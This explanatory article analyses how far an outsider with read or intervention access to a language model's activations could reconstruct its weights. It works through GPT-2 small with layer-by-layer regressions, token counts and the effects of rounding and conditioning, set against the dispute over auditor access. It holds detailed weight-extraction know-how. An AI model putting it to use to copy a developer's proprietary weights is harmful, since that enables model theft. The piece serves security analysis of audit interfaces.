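# Reconstructing model weights from read access to intermediate activations

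## Weights, activations and the kinds of access in dispute

A neural network's weights are the numbers it learns in training. They stay fixed while the network runs, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes in turning an input into an output, and they change with every input. To reconstruct weights from activations, someone records what goes into and comes out of the network's internal steps, on enough inputs, and solves for the weights that connect the two. Where a step is multiplication by a matrix, this is ordinary regression.

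The possibility matters because outside auditors want to see activations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that external evaluators can often only send prompts to a company's language model (a program that continues text) and study the replies. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that a rigorous audit requires access to the model's internals. Companies resist, citing trade secrets and privacy, and *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) calls the dispute unresolved. The paper describes how little access outsiders had even after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven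 questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved.

One apparent compromise is to let auditors read activations while the weights stay on the company's servers. This protects the company only if auditors can't reconstruct the weights from the activations. Casper and colleagues note that an interface that never returns weights directly may still allow reconstruction if it returns the products of weights and activations. Charnock and colleagues list reverse engineering and weight theft among the risks of deeper access without safeguards, though they think evaluators are unlikely to leak a company's secrets.

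### One token's path through GPT-2 small

The running example is GPT-2 small, whose weights are public, so anyone can check a reconstruction against the original. It is the smallest of four language models that OpenAI described in 2019 and is tiny by current standards. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues) gives it 12 transformer blocks, a width of 768, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a context of at most 1,024 tokens. Hugging Face's *GPT-2*, the documentation for a software library that runs the model, lists 12 attention heads per block. Modular's *Step 01*, part of a tutorial on rebuilding GPT-2, gives a feed-forward width of 3,072, four times the model width. The account below follows *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022), whose pseudocode lists the learned numbers in every operation. Unlike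 in that paper, vectors here are rows and stand to the left of the matrix.

To process the last token of the prompt "The ferry leaves at", the model first looks up two rows of 768 numbers and adds them. One row comes from a table with a row for every token in the vocabulary, and the other from a table with a row for every position. Both tables are weights, so their sum, the token's first activation, is just two rows of weights added together. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this the first state of the residual stream, a running vector for each token to which every later layer adds its output.

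A block begins with normalisation. The model takes a copy of the 768 numbers in the stream, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, which brings every token's vector to a common scale. It then multiplies each number by a learned factor and adds a learned offset. These factors and offsets are the 1,536 weights in each normalisation, while the mean, the standard deviation and the rescaled vector are activations. Radford and colleagues placed this step at the start of each half of a block, so it doesn't rescale the stream itself.

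The first half of the block is attention, the only place where information passes from one token to another. Call the normalised vector n. The model multiplies it by three weight matrices and adds three bias vectors, which are also weights:

q = nW_Q + b_Q,  k = nW_K + b_K,  v = nW_V + b_V

The results (the query, the key and the value) are activations of 768 numbers each. The model cuts each of them into 12 pieces of 64, one per head. In every head it takes the dot product of the query for "at" with the key of each token up to and including "at", and divides it by √64 = 8. A softmax turns these scores sⱼ into positive shares that add up to one, aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σᵤ exp(sᵤ), and the head's output is the values mixed in those proportions, Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ. The model joins the twelve outputs end to end into 768 numbers, multiplies them by a fourth weight matrix, W_O, adds a bias, and adds the result to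 the stream. Programmers often call the shares aⱼ "attention weights", as does the library's documentation, but they are activations and change with every prompt.

The second half of the block, the feed-forward layer, treats each token separately. After another normalisation the model multiplies the vector, now m, by a 768 × 3,072 matrix, applies a fixed curve (GELU) to each of the 3,072 results, and multiplies by a 3,072 × 768 matrix to get back to the width of the stream:

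f = GELU(mW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

The matrices and biases are weights, and everything the model computes from them and m is an activation. GELU has no weights. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. Without it, the two matrix multiplications would reduce to one, and someone who saw only m and f could not determine W₁ and W₂ individually.

Twelve blocks make 24 such additions to the stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that the stream at any depth is the starting vector plus everything earlier layers have added. After the last block, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the token table again, this time transposed, to get 50,257 logits, one score for each possible next token. A final softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

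| Part of GPT-2 small | Weights, biases included | Activations for one token |
|---|---|---|
| Token table | 38,597,376 | 768, once the position row is added |
| Position table | 786,432 | in the same sum |
| Attention, 12 blocks | 28,348,416 | per block: 2,304 for query, key and value; one share per head for each token in view; 768 from the heads; 768 for the stream |
| Feed-forward, 12 blocks | 56,669,184 | per block: 3,072 before the curve, 3,072 after it; 768 for the stream |
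| Normalisation, 25 times | 38,400 | 768 each time |
| Output layer | none of its own (it reuses the token table) | 50,257 logits |

These counts follow from the dimensions, and their total, 124,439,808, matches the figure in Giles Thomas' *GPT-2 Parameter Counter*. (The original paper gave 117 million, which OpenAI later called an error.) Linear layers, which compute Y = XW plus a bias, contain more than 99% of the parameters if one counts the token table, which is also the matrix of the output layer. Someone who could solve for every linear layer would therefore have almost the whole model.

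### The ladder of access

A developer can limit an outsider to one of five levels of access: the text of replies, the logits, reading activations, changing activations, or the weights. Policy papers group roughly the same levels into black-box, grey-box and white-box access. Text shows only the token produced at each step, while logits show the scores of all 50,257 candidates, so an auditor can also see replies the model nearly gave.

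Read-only activation access lets a user read activations at chosen places in the network, called read sites. For GPT-2, Hugging Face's library can return the residual stream after the embedding and after each block. This gives 13 vectors of 768 numbers per token, or about ten million numbers for a full-length prompt. The library can also return the attention shares and the keys and values stored for reuse. The choice of site matters because consecutive readings of the stream are separated by a whole block with all its matrices, whereas a key is the direct output of a single matrix multiplication.

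An auditor might use such readings to look for lies. Goyal and colleagues worked with four language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters and a collection of their replies, labeled as lies or honest. For each model they trained a probe, a small neural network that classifies replies. The probes had between 1,200 and 30,000 parameters and were trained on 100 to 3,000 queries per model. The researchers gave the probes the reply text first, then the word probabilities, then hidden layers one at a time, starting from the output end. Only the first hidden layer was crucial, and more layers did not always help on kinds of lie that the probe had not seen in training. This work can be done with recorded activations, without intervening in the model while it runs.

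A working probe shows that the activations carry information about lying. To test whether the model uses that information to produce the lie, an auditor has to alter the model's computation. Suppose the model lies in answer to one question but answers a closely matched one honestly. The auditor records the activation at one site during the honest run, then repeats the lying run with the recorded vector substituted at the same site. If the reply becomes honest, that site plays a part in the lie. If the reply doesn't change, the probe may have detected a by-product of the lie rather than a cause, or the same information may reach the output by another route.

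Intervention access is permission to overwrite activations, or add to them, and observe the effect. Casper and colleagues describe another use, the latent-space attack, in which an auditor searches for changes to internal activations that make the model misbehave. They reason that some failures are easier to find this way than by varying the prompt. Hugging Face's library allows a limited form of intervention at GPT-2's input, where a caller can supply their own vectors in place of rows from the token embedding table.

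Access that allows intervening on activations usually allows reading them too, but not always. In *SEEK*, Chen and Fan (2022) studied secure inference, which uses cryptographic protocols to let a client use a server's model while both the input and the weights stay hidden. In the protocols they examined, a dishonest client could shift the intermediate values without being able to see them. The levels of access are therefore only roughly ordered, and an interface can grant one level without granting the one below it.

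Unlike these other kinds of access, weight access lets an outsider use the model without the developer. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines, without query limits or logs, and can retrain it for another purpose. The developer has no way to recall the copy, whereas it could close an interface within hours.

### Three meanings of "reconstruct"

In the strictest sense, reconstructing a model means recovering its exact weights, up to rounding. Chen and Fan argue that this is impossible from a service's ordinary outputs, because different sets of weights can produce identical outputs.

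The feed-forward layer shows why. Swap two of its 3,072 hidden units, by exchanging two columns of W₁, the matching entries of b₁ and the matching rows of W₂, and f stays the same for every input. The residual stream allows a more thorough disguise. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can rotate the stream, and every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behaviour. If R is a rotation, then (xR)(RᵀW) = xW, so the rotated vector and the rotated matrix give the old result. (They set normalisation aside. In GPT-2 the trick works exactly only after someone has folded the learned factors and offsets, and the subtraction of the mean, into the neighbouring matrices.)

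A looser goal is therefore to recover a functionally equivalent copy, which gives the same outputs as the original although its weights may be reordered, rotated or rescaled. The attack in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) produces such a copy, with the rows and columns of the weights in a different order from the original's. The difference doesn't protect the developer, because whoever holds the copy can run and retrain it just like the original. Someone who has recorded the original's activations can also reduce the difference, because a copy with a rotated residual stream would produce rotated activations, and they could detect the mismatch and correct for it.

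The loosest sense of reconstruction covers any model that behaves similarly on common inputs. Chen and Fan list two goals of this kind. Fidelity means matching the original's outputs as often as possible on inputs from a chosen distribution, while task accuracy means only doing the task as well as the original does. Such a copy can have a different number of layers and behave differently on unusual prompts. People make these imitations by training a new model on the original's replies, which requires only the lowest level of access. Therefore, only an exact or functionally equivalent copy would be evidence that activations reveal the weights.

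## Solving for one linear layer from its inputs and outputs

A linear layer multiplies every input by the same matrix, so each token's input and output give a set of linear equations in the layer's weights.

Consider a layer with two inputs, two outputs and no bias. An observer sees it turn (1, 2) into (4, 5) and (3, 1) into (7, 0). Only the first column of the weight matrix affects the first output. If that column is (a, c), then

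a + 2c = 4
3a + c = 7

and so a = 2 and c = 1. The second outputs, 5 and 0, give (−1, 3) for the second column in the same way. The matrix therefore has rows (2, −1) and (1, 3). The observer can check this on a third token, since the input (1, 1) should now give (3, 2).

Each column is a separate problem, but all the columns share the same inputs, so the number of tokens required depends on the width of the input, not on the number of weights. A layer with two inputs and a thousand outputs would have 2,000 weights, but two tokens would still be enough to find them, because each token would supply a thousand equations.

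### The general formula

For a layer with d inputs, stack N token vectors as the rows of a matrix X and the corresponding outputs as the rows of Y, so that Y = XW. When N is larger than d there are more equations than unknowns, and because of rounding usually no W satisfies all of them. Least squares picks the W that makes the sum of the squared entries of Y − XW as small as possible. At the minimum the derivative with respect to every entry of W is zero, which gives Xᵀ(Y − XW) = 0. If XᵀX has an inverse, it follows that

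W = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY.

The inverse of XᵀX exists exactly when X has full column rank, meaning that Xv = 0 only when v = 0. This is because if XᵀXv = 0, then vᵀXᵀXv, which is the squared length of Xv, is also 0, so Xv = 0. If the readings are exact, the formula then returns the true W, and no other matrix fits them.

The observer can treat a bias as one more row of W by adding a column of ones to X, so a layer with d inputs requires d + 1 independent rows in the enlarged X. *Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov et al., 2026) extends this to a network of stacked linear layers with a fixed activation function after each. If the observer sees every layer's output and the activation function is smooth, invertible and not a polynomial, one more input than the largest layer width is enough to determine all the weights, for almost every choice of inputs and weights. The algorithm inverts the activation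 function and then solves one regression per layer, using the same inputs throughout.

### What the observer has to see

Having at least d tokens doesn't guarantee full rank. The inputs (1, 2) and (2, 4) give only one independent equation, because the second is the first doubled. In GPT-2, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts with the same opening words give identical vectors for those words, and the duplicates don't increase the rank.

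The observer also needs both the layer's inputs and its outputs. With only the network's final outputs, the unknown weights of different layers are multiplied together and passed through nonlinear functions, so the equations are no longer linear. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026), which presents a method for recovering deep networks, makes the same point: numerical outputs add constraints but don't turn the problem into ordinary regression. Several stages of its method use hidden activations or the true weights of earlier layers, so the paper labels its results "assisted extraction". The exception is a model that is little more than one linear layer. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes attacks that recover the parameters of logistic regression by solving equations in its inputs and outputs.

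Sarangi and colleagues prove that 2q + 1 inputs and their final outputs are enough to determine the function computed by a smooth network with q parameters. For a network with the dimensions of GPT-2's feed-forward layer, that is 9,444,865 inputs. They also prove that 3,073 inputs are enough for a network of that size if the hidden activations are available and the activation function is invertible. The second theorem comes with an algorithm for computing the weights, while the first gives no practical way to compute them.

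GPT-2's activation function, GELU, is not invertible. Inputs of −0.5 and −1 both give outputs between −0.15 and −0.16. An observer who can read the values before GELU doesn't need to invert it. One who sees only the values after it could keep, for each hidden unit, just the tokens where that unit's output is positive, because each positive output comes from only one input. This requires more tokens, since the observer discards some for every unit.

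Finally, the weights have to stay the same throughout the recording. If the developer replaces the model halfway through, least squares returns a blend that matches neither version. An observer with more tokens than unknowns per column would notice, because the fitted matrix would leave errors much larger than rounding could explain. With exactly as many independent tokens as unknowns per column, some matrix always fits perfectly, so the observer can't detect the replacement from the errors.

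### Nearly identical inputs

Even independent inputs can give badly wrong weights when the readings contain errors. Suppose the second input in the example had been (1, 2.01) instead of (3, 1). Its true output is (4.01, 5.03), and with exact readings the observer would still find the right matrix. If the observer misreads 4.01 as 4.02, however, subtracting the first equation from the second leaves 0.01c = 0.02, so c = 2 and a = 0. This 0.25% error in one reading changes the first column from (2, 1) to (0, 2). The two inputs differ by only 0.01, so the observer must infer c from a change of 0.01 in the output, and the misreading doubles that change.

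The condition number of X measures this sensitivity. UConn's *Condition number of a matrix* (2018), a mathematics course handout, defines it as the largest factor by which a matrix stretches any vector, divided by the smallest. For X, these factors are its largest and smallest singular values. The condition number is infinite if the matrix sends some non-zero vector to zero. The table compares the two choices of second input.

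| Second input | Singular values of X | Condition number | First column if its second output reads 0.01 too high | Standard errors of a and c if σ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3.62 and 1.38 | 2.6 | (2.004, 0.998) | 0.0045 and 0.0063 |
| (1, 2.01) | 3.17 and 0.0032 | 1,004 | (0, 2) | 2.8 and 1.4 |

*Conditioning of linear systems*, a textbook chapter, shows that in a system with as many equations as unknowns, the relative error in the solution is at most the condition number times the relative error in the outputs. In the example, the misreading is about 0.18 per cent of the length of the output vector (4, 4.01), so the bound on the error in the column is 177 per cent. The actual error is 100 per cent. As a rule of thumb, when the condition number is 10ᵗ, the solution has about t fewer accurate digits than the outputs.

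The bound describes the worst case. For the typical case, write the readings as Y = XW + E, where the errors in E have mean zero and variance σ² and are independent of one another. Substituting this into the formula gives W + (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀE, so the estimate is right on average, and the covariance matrix of the errors in each column is

σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹.

The square roots of its diagonal entries are the standard errors in the last column of the table. Along a direction in which X has singular value s, the standard error is σ/s. Nearly identical inputs therefore make the estimate much less accurate, because the observer learns the layer's response to what the inputs have in common but almost nothing about its response to the difference between them.

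The wrong column (0, 2) still predicts well on inputs like the recorded ones. It gives a first output of 4.01 for (1, 2.005), where the true value is 4.005. But for (3, 1), which is unlike the recorded inputs, it predicts 2 instead of 7. A close fit to the recorded tokens is therefore weak evidence that the weights are right. To check them, an observer has to try inputs of a different kind.

How spread out a real model's activations are has to be measured, but the spread doesn't matter to an observer who can choose the layer's inputs. Zhang, Zheng and Bao (2025) point out in *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model* that an input with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere makes the layer output one row of its weights. In the example, the input (1, 0) gives (2, −1).

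### Directions the inputs never reach

If the recorded inputs don't span the whole input space, the smallest singular value of X is zero and the recording cannot determine all of W. For example, suppose the only inputs are (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the first output for (1, 2) is 4. The first column of W, (a, c), must then satisfy a + 2c = 4, which (2, 1), (0, 2) and (4, 0) all do. The second input adds no new constraint because it is twice the first. In general, W and W + Z give the same output on every recorded token whenever XZ = 0. The recording therefore determines what W does to any linear combination of the recorded inputs, but not what it does to a vector perpendicular to all of them.

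The usual choice among the candidates is the matrix whose squared entries have the smallest sum, which gives zero output in directions at right angles to every observed input. Here that matrix has rows (0.8, 1) and (1.6, 2). It is exactly right for (1, 2) and (2, 4) and nearly right for (1, 2.1), where it gives (4.16, 5.2) instead of (4.1, 5.3). But for (2, −1), which lies in one of those unobserved directions, it gives (0, 0) instead of (3, −5).

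Jiang, Potluri and Ho (2023), in *Scalable Scan-Chain-Based Extraction of Neural Network Models*, ran into this problem with networks that recognise handwritten digits. They simulated an attacker who feeds in random inputs and reads every layer's output through a chip's test circuitry. One network had 784 inputs followed by layers of 256, 64, 32 and 10 units. They used 785 random inputs, which was enough in number for every layer, but the resulting inputs to the third layer, with a 1 appended for the bias, spanned only 46 of 65 dimensions, and those to the fourth only 31 of 33. The network's activation function was a sigmoid, which maps every number into the range from 0 to 1, and many units gave outputs so close to 0 or 1 that they hardly varied.

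For those layers, Jiang and colleagues chose the solution whose squared entries had the smallest sum. The copy recognised 97.21 per cent of 10,000 test digits, the same as the original. In one third-layer unit they examined, most of the copy's errors on the test digits were below a billionth. Even with 550 inputs, too few to determine the first layer, most of their copies reached about 90 per cent accuracy. They still class such copies as accurate rather than faithful, because the weights in the affected layers can differ from the originals. Testing on ordinary digits also can't show how a copy would classify an unusual image.

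Even if one layer's inputs don't span every dimension, the next layer's inputs still can. In a deeper network that Jiang and colleagues tested, the third layer's inputs spanned 107 of 129 dimensions, but the inputs to the next two layers had full rank. This is possible because the nonlinear activation function after a linear layer can add dimensions to a set of vectors, which the linear layer alone can't do.

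An observer can treat a tiny singular value as zero, as the attack in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* does by discarding every singular value below a chosen fraction of the largest. Raising this threshold reduces numerical error but loses more information about the weights. In the example with (1, 2.01), discarding the smaller singular value changes the misread column from (0, 2) to about (0.8, 1.6), which is still wrong but is hardly affected by the misreading.

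### Rounding and other reading errors

Even an interface that works perfectly returns rounded numbers. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that, according to *What is bfloat16 arithmetic* (2020), has a precision of eight binary digits, or about three decimal digits. Rounding can therefore change a number by up to 0.2 to 0.4 per cent, depending on where the number lies between two powers of two.

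Rounding to bfloat16 is enough to ruin the badly conditioned example. Near 4, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.03 apart, so 4.01 becomes 4, and the first column comes out as (4, 0) instead of (2, 1). The inputs (1, 2) and (3, 1) cause no trouble, because bfloat16 represents small whole numbers exactly.

When only Y contains errors, they largely average out. If they are positive as often as negative and unrelated to the inputs, the standard error of the estimated weights falls with the square root of the number of tokens, so four times as many similar tokens halve it. The extra tokens have to be new, because running the same prompt again will normally produce the same rounding errors.

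The textbook's worst-case bound is much the same for small errors in X, but more data doesn't remove the bias these errors cause. Suppose a layer has one weight, equal to 2, and its inputs have an average square of 1. The observer's readings of those inputs contain independent errors with an average square of 0.25. Least squares divides the average product of reading and output, which is 2, by the average squared reading, which is 1.25, to get 1.6. With more tokens, the estimate converges to 1.6 instead of 2.

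The same thing happens in a full matrix. Let S = XᵀX/N, computed from the true inputs, and let every entry of X carry an independent reading error of variance τ². As the number of tokens grows, the estimate approaches

(S + τ²I)⁻¹SW,

where I is the identity matrix. Along a principal direction of S in which the inputs have average square λ, this multiplies the true response by λ/(λ + τ²). Directions in which the inputs vary strongly come through almost unchanged. Where λ equals τ² the response shrinks by half, and where λ is much smaller it nearly disappears. An observer who knows τ² can subtract it before taking the inverse, but where λ is far below τ² the remainder is too uncertain to be much use.

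Rounding puts errors into X only in some set-ups. If the model runs in bfloat16, the layer multiplies the rounded vector, so the observer has the exact input and only the output contains new error. Hardware that follows Intel's bfloat16 specification, described on the same page, adds up the products in 32-bit precision, so most of that error comes from the last rounding. If the model computes in 32-bit precision and the interface rounds the copies it sends out, both X and Y contain errors. The same is true if the developer deliberately adds noise to them.

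Low precision can also help the observer. If the weights are bfloat16 numbers, each can take only certain values. Near 0.05, these values are about 0.00024 apart, so an observer whose estimate is within 0.00012 of the true weight can recover it exactly by rounding to the nearest allowed value.

### Counting tokens for GPT-2

Ignoring the biases, 768 tokens with linearly independent inputs determine GPT-2 small's first feed-forward matrix and 3,072 determine the second, one for each row of the matrix. Both matrices have 2,359,296 weights, but each token supplies 3,072 equations for the first and only 768 for the second. A full prompt has 1,024 tokens, so one could be enough for the first matrix. The second would take at least three, which supply exactly 3,072 tokens. Solving for its bias as well takes 3,073 tokens, so the observer would need a fourth prompt.

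The bias causes a different problem in the first matrix. Its inputs come from a normalisation step, mᵢ = gᵢzᵢ + tᵢ, where gᵢ and tᵢ are the learned factor and offset and the mean-subtracted numbers zᵢ add up to zero. If none of the factors is zero, then for every token

Σᵢ mᵢ/gᵢ = Σᵢ tᵢ/gᵢ,

and the right-hand side is a constant. One particular combination of the 768 inputs therefore never changes, and no prompt can separate its effect from that of the bias. With the column of ones there are 769 unknowns per hidden unit, but even a million tokens contain at most 768 independent rows. Someone could add any multiple of (1/g₁, …, 1/g₇₆₈) to a column of W₁ and adjust the bias to compensate, and no output would change.

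The observer therefore can't recover the exact W₁ and b₁ from this layer's inputs and outputs alone. They can still build a functionally equivalent copy, because with 768 independent rows, all the remaining solutions give the same outputs for every vector the normalisation can produce. The query, key and value matrices have the same ambiguity because they also follow a normalisation.

These counts are minimums that assume exact readings and independent vectors. Sarangi and colleagues' theorem doesn't guarantee independence here, because it concerns inputs that can vary continuously, whereas a prompt can only select from 50,257 tokens. Still, recording the 3,073 tokens for the second matrix would take only a few tens of megabytes. Every prompt passes through all twelve blocks, so the same few prompts could also supply equations for the other eleven blocks if the interface returned the inputs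 and outputs of their matrices too.

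## Extending the argument from one layer to a whole transformer

An observer can solve for most of a transformer's matrices without reading both the input and the output of each one. Between the matrices, the model applies functions such as GELU and softmax, which contain no weights, so anyone who knows the architecture can compute their results. If the architecture is secret, the observer has to guess it. The location of the readings within each block determines which matrices the observer can solve for.

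### Feed-forward layers and normalisation

Three readings per token are enough to recover both weight matrices in GPT-2's feed-forward layer: the residual stream x just before the layer, the 3,072 numbers h that enter GELU, and the residual stream just after the layer.

The input to W₂ is GELU(h), which the observer can compute. The layer adds its output f to the stream, so subtracting x from the later reading gives f. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026) therefore treats access to the layer's output and access to the stream after it as equivalent. But rounding in the stream makes the subtraction less accurate than reading f directly. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers between 64 and 128 are 0.5 apart, so adding a contribution of 0.2 to a stream value near 100 can leave it unchanged.

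The input to W₁ is the normalised vector m. The observer can standardise x just as the model does, which gives a vector z that lacks only the learned factors and offsets. If D is the matrix with the factors on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and t is the vector of offsets, then m = zD + t and

h = mW₁ + b₁ = z(DW₁) + (tW₁ + b₁).

A regression of h on z therefore returns the merged matrix DW₁ and a merged bias. It doesn't separate the factors from W₁, but a copy doesn't need them separated, because it can normalise without factors or offsets and then multiply by the merged matrix. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) merge the factors in the same way in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, for models with RMSNorm, a normalisation that divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean.

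Subtracting the mean still leaves one direction undetermined, which is harmless because adding the same number to every entry in a column of DW₁ changes no output. RMSNorm leaves no such direction because its output vectors can span every dimension, even though they all have the same length, apart from the effect of a tiny constant in the formula.

### Attention

If the interface returns queries, keys and values, the observer can recover W_Q, W_K and W_V with three ordinary regressions on z, which is now computed from the residual stream before the attention step. To recover W_O, the observer averages the values, weighted by the attention probabilities, to get each head's output, then regresses the change in the residual stream across the attention step on all the heads' outputs.

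Hiding the queries doesn't protect W_Q if the keys and the shares remain visible. The logarithm of a share is the score minus a constant that is the same for every token in view. In each head,

log aⱼ − log a₁ = q(kⱼ − k₁)ᵀ / 8,

which is linear in the 64 unknown numbers of the query q. A token with at least 65 tokens in view, itself included, can supply the 64 equations. Once the observer has the queries, W_Q is again an ordinary regression.

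If the interface returns the scores but neither queries nor keys, the observer can solve for the two matrices only as a product. Let W_Q and W_K now mean one head's 768 × 64 pieces, with the normalisation factors merged in, and leave out the biases. The score that token i gives token j is

sᵢⱼ = zᵢW_QW_Kᵀzⱼᵀ / 8 = zᵢMzⱼᵀ / 8,

where M = W_QW_Kᵀ has 768 rows and 768 columns. Multiplied out, zᵢMzⱼᵀ is a sum in which each entry of M appears once, multiplied by one number from zᵢ and one from zⱼ. The observer knows all those multipliers, whose full list is the Kronecker product of the two vectors. Each pair of tokens therefore gives one linear equation in 768² = 589,824 unknowns per head.

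*On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* sets the problem up this way and leaves it for future work because of its size. For a direct solution by the least-squares formula, the matrix to invert would fill about 1.4 terabytes in 32-bit precision. An observer whose readings the developer hasn't shuffled can avoid this. If a set of later tokens all look back at the same set of earlier tokens, their scores form a complete table,

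S = Z_later M Z_earlierᵀ / 8,

and two regressions, one for each side of M, replace the single enormous one. Prompts with the same opening provide such a table. In GPT-2, the minimum would be three full-length prompts that share their first 768 tokens, so that the remaining 256 positions in each add up to 768 later tokens.

M also has far fewer degrees of freedom than entries. Its rank is at most 64 because it is a product of matrices with 64 columns. Those matrices, W_Q and W_K, have 98,304 weights in total. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) points out that any invertible change of basis inside the head leaves M the same. For an invertible 64 × 64 matrix C, W_Q C and W_K(C⁻¹)ᵀ have the same product as W_Q and W_K. That removes 64² = 4,096 degrees of freedom and leaves 94,208, about a sixth of the number of entries in M. Methods that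 exploit low rank can therefore use fewer equations. To run the copy, the observer splits M into any two pieces whose product is M.

Many newer models use rotary position embedding, which rotates each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position. In the formula in *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026), this puts a known rotation between the query and the key, so M differs for each distance between tokens. The observer can solve for one distance at a time or build the rotation into the equations. The copy must match M at every distance, which restricts C to a separate rotation and rescaling in each of the head's 32 two-dimensional planes. This leaves C with 64 degrees of freedom instead of 4,096, so the observer can learn more about W_Q and W_K individually from the scores.

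When the interface hides the values, the value and output matrices also appear as a product. Again ignoring biases, a head adds (Σⱼ aⱼzⱼ)W_VW_O to the stream, and the observer can compute the 768 numbers in brackets from the shares aⱼ and the stream. GPT-2's 12 heads together give 9,216 inputs, and one regression on them yields all 12 products. This takes about 9,200 independent tokens, or roughly nine full prompts. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* also derives this regression and runs it on small models, which it does not do for the query-key problem.

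This leaves W_V and W_O individually unknown, but *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) shows that only their product affects the attention output. The regression also couldn't separate the contributions of two heads with identical shares on every prompt, but any division of the combined contribution between them would still give a working copy. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses identical heads to prove that the outputs of multi-head attention don't always determine its parameters.

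| Readings from a GPT-2 block | What regression can recover |
|---|---|
| Stream before attention; queries, keys and values | W_Q, W_K and W_V |
| Stream before attention; keys and attention shares | W_Q and W_K |
| Stream before attention; attention scores | Query-key product for each head |
| Stream before and after attention; attention shares | Value-output product for each head |
| Stream before and after attention; values and attention shares | W_V and W_O |
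| Stream before and after the feed-forward layer; values before GELU | W₁ and W₂ |
| Stream before and after the feed-forward layer only | Neither W₁ nor W₂ |
| Stream before and after the whole block only | None of the block's matrices |

All the recovered matrices that follow a normalisation include its factors, and leave the one irrelevant direction open.

### Reading only between blocks

An interface can return the stream between blocks and nothing from inside them. Suppose the stream is x before a block and x′ after it. Then

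x′ − x = A + F(x + A),

where A is what attention adds and F is the feed-forward layer together with its normalisation. The observer sees only the sum of the two contributions. They can't compute the input to F without knowing A, and both A and F are nonlinear functions of what they receive. Least squares no longer applies, even with an unlimited number of tokens.

Hugging Face's library can return keys, values and attention probabilities as well as the residual stream between blocks, which is enough to solve for W_Q, W_K and W_V in every block of GPT-2. The stream after the embedding layer is the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding, so the observer can also recover both embedding tables, up to a constant vector that could be added to one and subtracted from the other. The three matrices in each block and the two tables make up about 49 per cent of the model's weights. The rest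 is mostly W_O and the feed-forward matrices, which have 5.3 million weights per block, including biases.

To fill in the rest, an observer would have to train a substitute. They would run a block with provisional weights on the recorded inputs, compare its outputs with the recorded ones, and adjust the weights by gradient descent until they matched. Because the stream is visible on both sides of every block, they could train each block separately, which should be easier than imitating the whole model from its replies. But unlike least squares, gradient descent on a nonlinear function may stop at weights that aren't the best fit. As with a single layer, even a good fit doesn't prove that the weights are right. Partial success isn't always useful either. *Extraction meets Distillation* notes that accurate directions for individual weight vectors don't necessarily produce a useful classifier.

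Methods for recovering weights through a nonlinear function generally require the observer to choose the input vectors. Bhattamishra and colleagues do this for a single attention head that outputs one number. With one input vector, the attention share is 1, so the output reveals the combined value and output weights. With two vectors, softmax reduces to an invertible function of the difference between two scores, so each query gives one linear equation in M. The method takes d² + d queries for a head with input width d, or a number proportional to d times the rank of M if that rank is low.

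The argument extends to an attention head followed by a feed-forward layer if every input is fed in twice, the second time with its sign reversed. The attention scores stay the same, but the head's output changes sign. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, satisfies ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) = u, so subtracting the second result from the first cancels the activation function. The same identity holds for GELU. However, the argument assumes a layer without biases, and no prompt in GPT-2 produces the negative of another prompt's vectors.

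Hasan and Vassilev's method works on a feed-forward layer alone. It estimates second derivatives by making small changes to the layer's input. Hasan and Vassilev use the vector after normalisation as that input, because normalisation adds second derivatives of its own that an attacker would have to separate out. A hidden unit whose column in W₁ is w contributes a multiple of wwᵀ to the matrix of second derivatives, so the whole matrix is a weighted sum of such terms. By fitting several of these sums at once, the method finds the direction of each column, but not its sign or position. Hasan and Vassilev then train the layer's remaining parameters. One set of measurements takes 2d² + 1 queries, which would be 1,179,649 for GPT-2's width of 768.

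The results from final outputs alone are weaker still. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) recovered almost all the weights in ReLU networks with eight hidden layers of eight units each, using freely chosen inputs and outputs in 64-bit precision. Earlier attacks on networks of similar width had barely passed the third layer, partly because the inputs reaching the deeper layers didn't span enough dimensions. A single feed-forward layer in GPT-2 has 3,072 hidden units, and its GELU activation lacks the sharp corners that these attacks use.

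### Weights that the readings miss

A mixture-of-experts model replaces a single feed-forward network with many, called experts, and a small layer called the router picks a few of them for each token. An observer gets equations for an expert only from the tokens sent to it. Suppose there are 64 experts, each with the dimensions of GPT-2's feed-forward layer, and the router sends each token to two of them. If the router spread tokens evenly, 3,072 tokens for each expert would require 98,304 tokens in total, or 96 full-length prompts instead of three.

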